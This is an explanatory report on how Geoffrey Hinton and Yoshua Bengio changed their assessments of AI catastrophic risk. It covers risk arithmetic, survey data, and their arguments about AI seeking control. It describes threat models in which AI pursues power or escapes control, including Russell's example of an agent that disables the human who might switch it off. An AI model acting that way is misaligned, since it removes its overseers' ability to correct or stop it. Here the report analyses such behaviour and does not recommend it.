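# Late-career reversals on AI risk among deep learning pioneers and alignment researchers

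## What counts as changing one's mind about AI risk?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. In 2023, both began to warn publicly that AI could escape human control. Some researchers who had spent years trying to prevent that now think the danger is smaller than they once thought. In this report, a reversal is a large, publicly stated change, in either direction, in how dangerous a person thinks advanced AI is.

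Reversals get attention because the people who make them know the subject well. It is harder to tell what changed in each case, because "worried about AI" can describe a forecast, a mood or a choice of job, and one of these can change without the others.

### Neural networks and their pioneers

A neural network is a computer program that consists of many simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with connections between them. The units sit in layers. During training the network receives an example, say a photograph, and produces an answer. An algorithm then works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts its strength, so that the next answer comes out slightly better. After enough repetitions the network can recognise a cat, although nobody ever wrote down a rule for what a cat looks like. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers, large datasets and a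 great deal of computing power. Current general-purpose AI systems all rest on neural networks, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). (Bengio chairs that report, and Hinton is one of its senior advisers.)

When Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead idea. *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM profile of Hinton, Bengio and their colleague Yann LeCun, traces this bad reputation to a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that gave readers the impression such networks were nonsense. Critics also expected training to get stuck in "local minima", settings of the connections where every small adjustment makes the answers worse even though much better settings exist. LeCun says people were won over by experiments rather than theorems, as really bad local minima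 turned out to be rare and bigger networks worked better.

Each of the three contributed a technique that became standard. Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the method for tracing an error back through a network's layers. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detector across a whole image, and Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity in the network. Their methods became widely accepted in 2012, when Hinton and two students won a contest in identifying objects in photographs by a large margin. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing" (award citation, in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019).

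### Alignment and catastrophe

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It is a research problem because training rewards measurable results, which can differ from what people intend. A developer may specify an objective that only roughly matches the real goal, or a system may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but causes unintended behavior in new situations.

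Most such failures would be ordinary malfunctions. The larger fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. This fear rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining influence, because these help with almost any goal. Hinton made the same point in 2023 when he called control "a very good subgoal", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system with the wrong objectives might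 try to, and might work against the people who want to contain it.

"Catastrophe" has no fixed meaning in these debates. Carlsmith estimated only the probability that AI systems seeking power over humans would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes outcomes that kill a large fraction of humanity and ones that severely damage human rights and democracy, even when a person deliberately tells an AI to do harm. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore disagree, and someone who starts using the word more broadly will sound more worried without having changed any belief.

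People can also change what they worry about. According to the profile in Communications of the ACM, around the time of the Turing Award Hinton was concerned about the misuse of autonomous weapons and LeCun about government surveillance. Someone who moves from fears like these to fear of losing control of AI altogether was already worried, so "from optimist to pessimist" describes the change poorly. It still counts as a reversal if the new fear is about a much larger danger.

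### Four parts of a view

A person's view of AI risk has at least four parts that can change separately. The first is the timeline, or when the person expects AI to match or exceed human ability across most tasks. The second is the conditional risk, or how likely they think catastrophe is if someone builds superhuman AI (for Bengio, AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks). The third is how much attention they give the matter, and the fourth is what they do about it.

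Timeline and conditional risk are matters of credence, which is degree of belief expressed as a probability, and they combine by multiplication:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(superhuman AI by that date) × P(catastrophe given superhuman AI)

A hypothetical researcher gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Her estimate of the total risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. A few years later, impressive new systems persuade her that the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is 75%. She still puts the conditional risk at 20%, so her total rises to 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. Her estimate is now fifteen times higher, though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous superhuman AI would be.

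The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it leaves out catastrophes from AI that falls short of superhuman. In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith worked through an example that includes them. An 80% chance that a future model is "scary smart", with a 50% chance of doom if it is and 10% if it isn't, gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. The short formula would have given 40%. Second, the formula makes it easy to treat the two factors as independent, which they probably aren't. Bengio points out that if superhuman AI takes many more decades, people will have more time to prepare, so a shorter timeline is a reason to raise the conditional risk. The invented researcher who held hers at exactly 20% probably should have raised it a little.

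This kind of rising worry can even be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts. In it, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is therefore 8%. You are also 80% confident that after a mile you will see no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will have learned nothing about how big waterfalls are. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable should expect to grow more worried as it gets nearer.

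If a person's credences are coherent, the chance that a given credence will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1 in x. A researcher whose estimate of AI risk rose from 1% to 15% should therefore have thought beforehand that such a change had at most a 1 in 15 chance of ever happening. Either she met evidence that was surprising given her earlier beliefs, or she hadn't thought very hard about her original estimate. Both are common, and an outside observer can't tell which happened.

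A person's estimate of conditional risk can also change without any news. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. Soon after making the estimate public, he realised he was in effect predicting that, when he saw machines better than humans at science and strategy, he would feel 92% sure that all would be well. He did not expect to feel that way. By May 2022 his overall estimate was above 10%, which implies a conditional risk above 15% if the 65% stayed the same. At least part of this rough doubling came from comparing two of his own numbers.

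The conditional risk has parts of its own. Bengio proposes a poll with four statements. A is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately direct such an AI towards something catastrophic. C is that, given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences will hold even so. All four assume no relevant change in regulation. The risk is then approximately

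P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

where the middle term is the probability that B or C happens, treating them as independent. Put in some made-up values: 50% for A, 50% for B, 20% for C and 80% for D. The result is 6%. Now suppose that an alignment researcher becomes far more optimistic about alignment and cuts C from 20% to 5%. The result falls only to 5.25%, because deliberate misuse was doing most of the work. With a low value for B the same change of mind would matter a great deal. "Alignment looks easier than I thought" and "AI is less dangerous than I thought" are different statements, and it is worth checking which of them a newly optimistic researcher has made.

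Paying more attention to a risk is different from thinking it more likely. Carlsmith describes working on AI risk for years among people whose "head was convinced, but not their gut". They could state the argument and give a probability, but at some level they still expected life to go on as normal. The language models of 2022 and 2023 did not surprise him much as far as his explicit beliefs went, but they alarmed him anyway. An onlooker would have seen him become more worried about AI, but much of the change was that he had started to feel what he already believed.

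A survey of 111 AI experts shows the same gap. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still think that somebody should work on it.

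Action is the easiest part of a change of mind to observe, but perhaps the worst guide to the other parts. Hinton, then 75, left Google in May 2023 partly because he had changed his mind and partly, Brown reports, because of his age. Actions also depend on the stakes. Bengio argues that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious precautions because the harm would be so large. Someone who accepts that argument might change careers without changing their estimate of the probability.

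### Immersion and what it might do

Immersion means many years of close work, and a person can be immersed in building neural networks, in the arguments about AI risk, or in both. Those arguments concern what goals an advanced system might have, whether it would seek power, and what would stop it. People who know neural networks well often don't know these arguments, and vice versa. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their publications are good evidence that they understand AI systems, but no evidence that they have read the risk literature.

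Field measured the difference by asking respondents how familiar they were with particular concepts. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, as had 70% of academics. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, which is inconsistent with these figures. No one was that unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms. The safety researchers in the sample knew the risk concepts better than their colleagues did, and machine learning slightly less well. The respondents least familiar with the risk concepts were also the least concerned.

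The survey can't establish that reading the arguments makes people worry, since people who already worry are the most likely to read them. The sample is also limited. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Still, it seems safe to say that people often have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other, because that claim depends only on the large gap in familiarity, not on the exact percentages.

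[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The modest claim that the two kinds of knowledge often come apart looks safe, since it needs only the large gap in familiarity and not the exact percentages."]

How immersion in a field affects a person's judgement is an open question. It may entrench their views, so that contrary evidence moves them less than it should because of the years they have invested. Motivated reasoning, reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, is a likely cause, because few people want to learn that their life's work is dangerous, or that the danger they gave their career to was never very large. Alternatively, immersion may give insight. Somebody who has trained networks for forty years may see what a new result means well before others do, and somebody who has spent ten years on the risk arguments knows which premise the conclusion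 depends on, and so notices when it fails.

According to University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton recalled that he, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on neural networks when almost everyone else in computer science had given them up. They were right, which suggests insight, but decades of being right against the consensus could also teach a person to discount criticism. In Communications of the ACM, Hinton advised young researchers to follow their intuitions, because they should if their intuitions are good, and if their intuitions are bad it makes no difference what they do. That advice can help researchers persist with an unpopular idea, but it is a poor way to find out that they are wrong.

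The two hypotheses predict different things. If immersion in the work entrenches people's views, immersed people should change their minds later than equally well-informed people with less invested, and only on stronger evidence. If immersion gives insight, they should change their minds earlier, or for reasons that depend on details of the work. Both could be true of one person, who might resist a conclusion for years and then understand the case for it better than anyone.

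For an outsider, a reversal is mostly higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is rather than about the question itself. Suppose you add up a month of household receipts while tired. The receipts are evidence of what you spent. Your tiredness is not, but it is a reason to doubt your sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) lists fatigue and bias among the everyday sources of such evidence, along with disagreement from someone equally thoughtful and well informed. Many philosophers think you should become less confident in the total, but others reply that if you added correctly, the receipts still support it just as strongly.

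Most people haven't examined the evidence behind Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's views on AI risk, so they have to go by what is known about the two men. When either man's conclusion differs from the one he gave for years, they have to judge whether he got new evidence or whether his reasoning was unreliable, either then or now.

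## What did Geoffrey Hinton believe before 2023, and what changed?

Before 2023, Hinton discussed AI risk on the record at least twice, in a conversation at a conference in 2015 and in a long interview in 2018. These remarks are better evidence of his views at the time than anything he has said about them since, because people who change their minds often misremember what they used to think.

### The record from 2015 and 2018

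*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at the Royal Society in London, where Hinton gave the keynote. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that machines much smarter than people could end humanity. Earlier that day, he had complained that some people think the problem of controlling AI is hopeless and others think it will solve itself, so neither camp makes any effort. Hinton told him that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was in the hopeless camp. When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton gave a political reason, that governments would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom then asked why he did the research at all, and Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

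When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but otherwise less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In 2015, Hinton already doubted that people could control something smarter than themselves, but he thought the problem was further off than many of his colleagues did. In Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. Hinton did not expect it before 2070.

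Hinton long thought that neural networks might succeed in a century, after his death, according to *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). This was partly because everyone in the early 1970s assumed that computers might get a thousand times faster, but not a billion times, he told Rothman. He worked out in his head that if a fast research computer had been running a program since 1985, the best AI systems of 2023 could catch up with it in under a second.

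The 2018 interview appeared in *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford's (2018) collection of conversations with AI researchers. Ford let his subjects revise their words before publication, so Hinton's answers are probably more considered than his remarks at the Royal Society. Ford asked when a machine might pass a two-hour Turing test by holding a wide-ranging conversation as well as a person could. Hinton said there was a reasonable probability that this would happen in 10 to 100 years, and a very small probability that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He also saw a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He named two existential threats "much bigger than AI": global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student who makes a lethal, very contagious virus with a long incubation period. He said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent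 systems".

Hinton wanted governments to treat autonomous weapons the way they treat chemical weapons, and he worried about the manipulation of voters. But he said that whether AI's benefits would outweigh its harms depended on social systems, not on the technology. He favoured "lots of regulation" and added that he was no expert on it.

He does not estimate in the interview how dangerous superhuman AI would be if it were built. Someone could rank it below nuclear war because they think it would be harmless, or because they think it would be deadly but won't arrive until after 2070. His remarks in 2015 suggest the second explanation, but they are weak evidence because they come from a conversation that was cut short.

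### Jokes and analog chips

In May 2023, Hinton said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He now thought there was a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in April 2022, had shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny.

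PaLM's ability to explain jokes helped change Hinton's mind because explaining a joke requires working out what the listener expects and how the punchline upsets it. In 2018 he had told Ford that it would be quite a long time before big neural networks could reason as well as people, so PaLM was doing something he had expected to come late.

Hinton also tried a joke of his own on ChatGPT. Rothman reports that when Fox News asked for an interview, Hinton replied "Fox News is an oxy moron" and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It said he was calling Fox News fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug. Some sceptics call such systems glorified autocomplete. Hinton answers that a system has to understand text to be really good at predicting the next word, so training it to predict forces it to understand.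 This argument is more convincing for an extremely good predictor than for a mediocre one, which might rely on shallow patterns. One has to test how much a particular model understands, and a new pun is a reasonable if crude way to do so.

Accounts differ on which system changed Hinton's mind. It was PaLM according to The Spectator's interview, ChatGPT according to Rothman's profile, and GPT-4 according to Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, who writes of an "epiphany" when it came out in 2023. Gardels also writes that Hinton regrets much of his life's work, though Hinton told the other two interviewers that he had no regrets. Hinton probably didn't change his mind at a single moment. He told The Spectator that he had believed brains were better for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, which puts the change in 2022 or early 2023 and is consistent with all three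 systems.

Hinton's other reason came from his own research. During his last few years at Google, he was trying to build AI on analog hardware, which works more like a brain. In an ordinary digital system, the weights, or connection strengths, are numbers stored in memory. In his design, they would be physical properties of the chip. He hoped this would cut power use from a megawatt to thirty watts, roughly what a brain uses. But nobody could copy the weights from one chip to another, so each system would have to learn everything for itself, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware died. He called this "mortal computing". According to Rothman, Hinton came to think, with regret, that digital systems might be more powerful.

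### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton's argument for this starts from the fact that everything a digital network has learned is in its weights. Any computer that runs the same program with the same weights will behave the same way. What a network has learned can therefore be copied as a file, and if one machine breaks, another can take over.

Identical copies of a network can also learn in parallel. Suppose a developer gives each of a thousand copies a different batch of text. Each copy computes how its weights should change to do better on its batch, and the developer applies the average of these changes to every copy. The copies stay identical, and each learns from all thousand batches while processing only one. Developers already train large models in much the same way.

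People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another. As Hinton explained to Ford in 2018, he can't give you his, and they would be no use to you because your brain isn't wired like his. He can only show or tell you things until your own connections change enough for you to respond as he does.

Some rough numbers give an idea of the difference. In 2019, linguists led by Christophe Coupé measured speech in 17 languages and found that it conveys about 39 bits of information per second on average. A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. To pass that on by talking would take

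16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 410 billion seconds ≈ 13,000 years

A data link that carries 100 gigabits per second would do it in under three minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because networks store a lot of redundant detail, and a short sentence can tell you a great deal if you already know the background. "The bridge is out" is only a few bits but may change your whole journey. Still, even if 99% of the network were redundant, conveying the rest by talking would take 130 years.

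Hinton also overstates how freely copies of a model share what they learn. He told The Spectator that when one agent learns something, all the others know it instantly. But developers generally released the chatbots of 2023 with fixed weights, so the copies shared what they learned during training, but a copy that picked something up from a user afterward didn't pass it on to the rest. Sharing also depends on the copies staying nearly identical. If two of them train separately for a long time on different subjects, averaging their weights can produce a network that is bad at both.

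Even with these corrections, the argument gives a good reason to think that a digital system can learn from far more experience than any person could have. Hinton has said, as Brown reports, that language models know a thousand times as much as a human does, with far fewer connections. (They have also read far more than any human, so this doesn't show that they learn more from each page.)

By 2018, Hinton already had most of the ideas behind his later view. He told Martin Ford that people can't share connection strengths, and he predicted that advanced AI would consist of communities of systems, because a community can see more data than one system can. At the time he thought this made AI systems similar to people, who also learn most of what they know from one another. In 2023 he came to think that digital systems would be much better than people at learning from one another.

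These points don't by themselves show that AI is dangerous. A system could know a thousand times more than any person and still only answer questions. Easy copying lets a developer quickly apply a safety improvement to every copy, but it also reproduces any flaw in all of them.

Hinton has two further arguments for why highly capable AI would be dangerous. The first is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. His example for The Spectator was a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon to control its mother by making her pick it up. The second argument is evolutionary. If there are several different superhuman AIs, he argues, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and being nice to humans may not help it do so.

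The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two because it depends on AI systems reproducing on their own. Companies now decide which models to copy, and they mostly pick the useful ones, which is more like dog breeding than natural selection. That could change, and Hinton only said what would follow if an AI ever got the idea of copying itself.

Hinton made a similarly conditional claim in his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. As Gardels reports it, he concluded that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it, so the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants to. The argument about shared weights supports the claim that people couldn't stop it, but isn't evidence that it would want control.

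### How much of it was a reversal?

Hinton's statements can be sorted into the four parts of a view of AI risk.

| | 2015 and 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | AI no sooner than 2070; a two-hour Turing test in 10 to 100 years | AI smarter than people in perhaps 20 years, perhaps 5 |
| Conditional risk | No estimate, but doubts that the less intelligent can control the more intelligent | The same doubts, and a guess that AI will take over |
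| Attention | Ignores the existential threat; worries about weapons and elections | Has trouble sleeping for months |
| Action | Does research at Google | Leaves Google and gives public warnings |

Hinton's timeline clearly moved a long way, but it is harder to judge whether his view of the risk if AI surpasses people changed too. When he explained to The Spectator why people might not be able to control AI, he used the same argument as in 2015, including the exception for a mother and her baby. But in October 2023 he told an audience in Toronto that his best guess was that AI systems "will take over", though he hoped he was wrong, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Nothing he said in 2015 or 2018 was as strong as that. His new opinion of digital intelligence may explain the stronger claim, because AI should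 be harder to control the further it gets ahead of people.

Hinton's change counts as a reversal, since he went from telling people not to worry about ultra-intelligent systems to warning that they might kill everyone. But most of the traceable change is a shorter timeline. The belief he most clearly abandoned, that brains are better than computers, was about capability. His estimate of the risk if such systems are built probably rose too, but he never gave a figure for it, so nobody can say by how much. It may not have risen at all, because a shorter timeline can multiply the total risk on its own.

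Leaving Google may have made Hinton easier to believe, but it is weaker evidence of how much his views on AI changed than the headlines suggested. He called his reasons "complicated". He found technical work harder at his age because it requires remembering many details. He wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside the company. He also thought that people who work for a company censor themselves to some extent, even if the company doesn't ask them to. His change of mind about AI was another reason, but he might well have retired around then without it. He wasn't protesting against Google, which he said had behaved responsibly by holding its chatbots back until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI left it no choice.

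He also declined to sign the 2023 petition for a six-month pause in AI research, because he thought China wouldn't stop.

### From 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Hinton didn't want to put a number on the risk. When The Spectator's interviewer pressed him, he said 50%. He reasoned, very sloppily by his own admission, that if there are two alternatives and you understand very little, you should give each of them half. But the result depends on how you count the alternatives. If the possibilities are that AI kills everyone, takes over but keeps people around, or stays under control, the chance of extinction drops to a third.

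He has since put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20% (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This doesn't show that he has become less worried, because the 50% meant that he didn't know, and his guess in Toronto was about AI taking over, which needn't kill everyone.

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. He had mentioned this exception to Khatchadourian ten years earlier, and now he offered it as a solution. He said he didn't know how to do it technically. He had also pointed out a weakness in the comparison himself, telling The Spectator in 2023 that a mother and baby are not so far apart in intelligence, whereas AI will be much more intelligent than people. And evolution gave mothers their instincts, while under Hinton's proposal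 people, who are in the baby's position, would have to design them into AI. The goal is close to what alignment researchers were already trying to achieve, but the proposal does show that Hinton is not counting on people to keep control by force or cleverness.

By September 2026 Hinton was explaining the danger with a thought experiment, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Someone tells an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI decides that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in. Hinton says more intelligence would help if the AI's main concern were human well-being, but at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. He says it might understand perfectly well what people want and still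 take control, because that is the way to achieve its goal.

His policy views also became more definite. In 2018 he had little to say about regulation, and in 2023 he told Rothman that he didn't know what to do. In September 2026, after a closed briefing for senators, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, which he compared to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. He said regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In October he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to decide how securely developers must contain AI models capable of hacking, and to record failures.

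Some of what Hinton said that autumn echoed his earlier remarks. In October he said that people are "creating alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt. In 2023 he had told The Spectator that it was as if aliens had landed. On 3 November, Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reported his view that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. Hinton had told Rothman three years earlier that this was not an unreasonable thing to say, and that the same might be true of fossil fuels.

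### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made this charge on a New York Times podcast in September 2026. He added "Enough predictions" and said that the figure of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". Huang's view isn't wrong just because he has a financial interest, but Nvidia does make its money from the chips that AI runs on.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and also in 2025, when Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had already drawn a similar distinction in 2018, when he told Martin Ford that neural networks would become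 much better than people at interpreting medical images but remain much worse at reasoning about them. But a radiologist's job includes that reasoning, so his advice about training was still bad.

"All" is too strong. Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work when most of his field thought they wouldn't, and Huang's company owes much of its fortune to his being right. Hinton did expect too much of backpropagation in the 1980s, and he was too early about radiologists, but he was too cautious about general AI. "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here", he said in 2025, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*. Someone correcting for his record on general AI should expect it sooner than he did.

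Hinton was broadly right that neural networks would get good at reading radiology scans, but wrong about what would happen in hospitals as a result. That mistake is a serious problem for his argument about extinction, which relies on the same kind of step from what AI will be able to do to what will happen in the world.

Hinton replied to Huang in the Guardian in October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that if someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on. He also said that a few years ago people dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

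The bus example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a 10% risk is too small to matter, but Huang was asking where the 10% came from. There are crash statistics for buses but not for superhuman AI, so Huang is right that nobody measured Hinton's figure, which is a judgement. Any other figure, including one close to zero, would also be a judgement. Events can't easily settle the matter either, because Hinton already thought humanity would most likely survive, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check his estimate.

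The two men may agree more about what to do than their statements suggest. Constantin notes that in the same podcast, Huang said AI labs that lack control should not ship.

Hinton has since given a warning that is easier to check. In the November interview with Booth, he said that AI could cause a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. By 20 November, Kennedy (2026) had reported the warning under the headline *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Hinton said only that such an incident could happen, but if none has happened by the end of 2027, Huang will have a better example of a failed prediction than radiology.

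## Why did Yoshua Bengio set the risk aside for years and then change?

Yoshua Bengio used to dismiss the danger more firmly than Hinton did. In a 2018 interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that AI might improve itself until it threatened humanity. Bengio replied that such scenarios were not realistic and did not fit how researchers built AI. He allowed that things might be different in a few decades, "but that is science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but feared that it drew attention away from killer robots, political advertising and biased data, which governments could address immediately.

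Bengio had given a similar answer two years earlier, when Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* whether AI could start improving itself and become hard to control. He said that machine learning was a slow process of gathering information from millions of examples, and that machines improved only in very specialised ways. He said the machines were still so dumb that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field.

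That was a fair description of the AI of 2016, but Musk and Hawking were worried about later systems. A reader made this objection in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, an online discussion of the interview, saying that Bengio had answered the claim that extinction was imminent but had not addressed the possibility that it would come later. In the same discussion, a PhD student in Bengio's lab who had talked to him about the risk several times wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue". So at least one person who worked with him thought he was already taking the risk more seriously, two years before he called it science fiction.

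In March 2019 he gave another reason for his lack of concern, according to The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019). He dismissed the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine with human emotions turns on its creator, as "ridiculous". Machines have no egos and are not slaves who want to be freed, he said, and people imagine otherwise because they project their own psychology onto machines. This is a good argument against the Terminator scenario, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system has a goal and is good at pursuing it.

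### Accepting the argument and carrying on

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Bengio recalls that in 2019 he read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook. Russell argues that developers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, although nobody can write down everything that people care about. A powerful enough machine will then do damage wherever its objective leaves something out. Bengio writes that he understood this intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was good for the world and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

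*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records how Bengio handled Russell's argument at the time. It reproduces comments from late September 2019, when several well-known researchers argued on Facebook about whether AI would seek power. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article against fears of an AI takeover. Russell answered with a toy problem. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. With a 1% chance that the human intervenes, the agent delivers the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves the button alone and every time if it presses it. The best policy is to press the button, and the agent needs no hatred or survival instinct to find that policy.

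The result depends on pressing the button having no downside for the agent. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If retaliation stops the agent more than 1% of the time, the agent does better to leave the human alone. Russell's example therefore proves that a harmless goal can make harmful behaviour optimal, but it does not show how often this happens.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell and then summed up both sides. He thought the main question was whether people could close the gap between what they want and what their machines pursue. He was "afraid that it's not clear we can for sure", though he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell did not want to take even that much risk with humanity's existence. He also worried that even if a safe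 method existed, one greedy or foolish person could still release a dangerous AI, though he said such machines were "not for tomorrow".

By the autumn of 2019, Bengio already held most of the premises of his later view. He accepted that AI could pursue the wrong goals without malice, that the problem might have no solution, and that a solution wouldn't stop people from misusing AI. None of this changed what he worked on. It is a clear case of what Joseph Carlsmith described, in which someone accepts an argument intellectually but not at a gut level.

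The essay also lists the beliefs that let him set the risk aside. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that because human-level AI was so distant, it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it difficult to design safety measures for it.

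That last belief is more reasonable than it may sound, because engineers can't do much to make a machine safe if they don't know how it will work. But all four beliefs fail if the long timeline is wrong.

### Why GPT-4 shortened his timeline

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He took the nonsense it sometimes produced as a sign that AI was still far from "system 2" abilities. Psychologists call fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognising a face, system 1, and slow, deliberate thinking, such as planning a journey, system 2. Neural networks had become very good at system 1 thinking but remained poor at system 2.

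Bengio had a professional interest in the difference. In 2018 he told Ford that system 2 was part of the path to human-level AI, and that reaching it would take new network architectures and new training methods. He borrowed an image from LeCun, in which researchers climb a hill and see more hills that it had hidden. Nobody could say how many remained. By early 2023 he had spent over two years on a method for training large networks that he hoped would bridge the gap.

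Within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, Bengio was increasingly impressed by it. He writes that its mastery of language was "completely unexpected" and that it could usually at least appear to reason. His earlier interviews help explain the surprise. In 2016 he told Knight that he would say a machine understood language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, and ChatGPT came close to that. In 2018 he told Ford that a computer would struggle to learn what words mean by reading lots of text unless it could link them to real things such as images or objects, but ChatGPT had learned its language from text.

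When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Bengio saw clear progress on system 2. OpenAI had not published the model's design, but he thought it likely that the company had kept the same underlying design and only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. If he was right, scaling up existing methods was enough to make progress on one of the problems he had expected to require a new idea.

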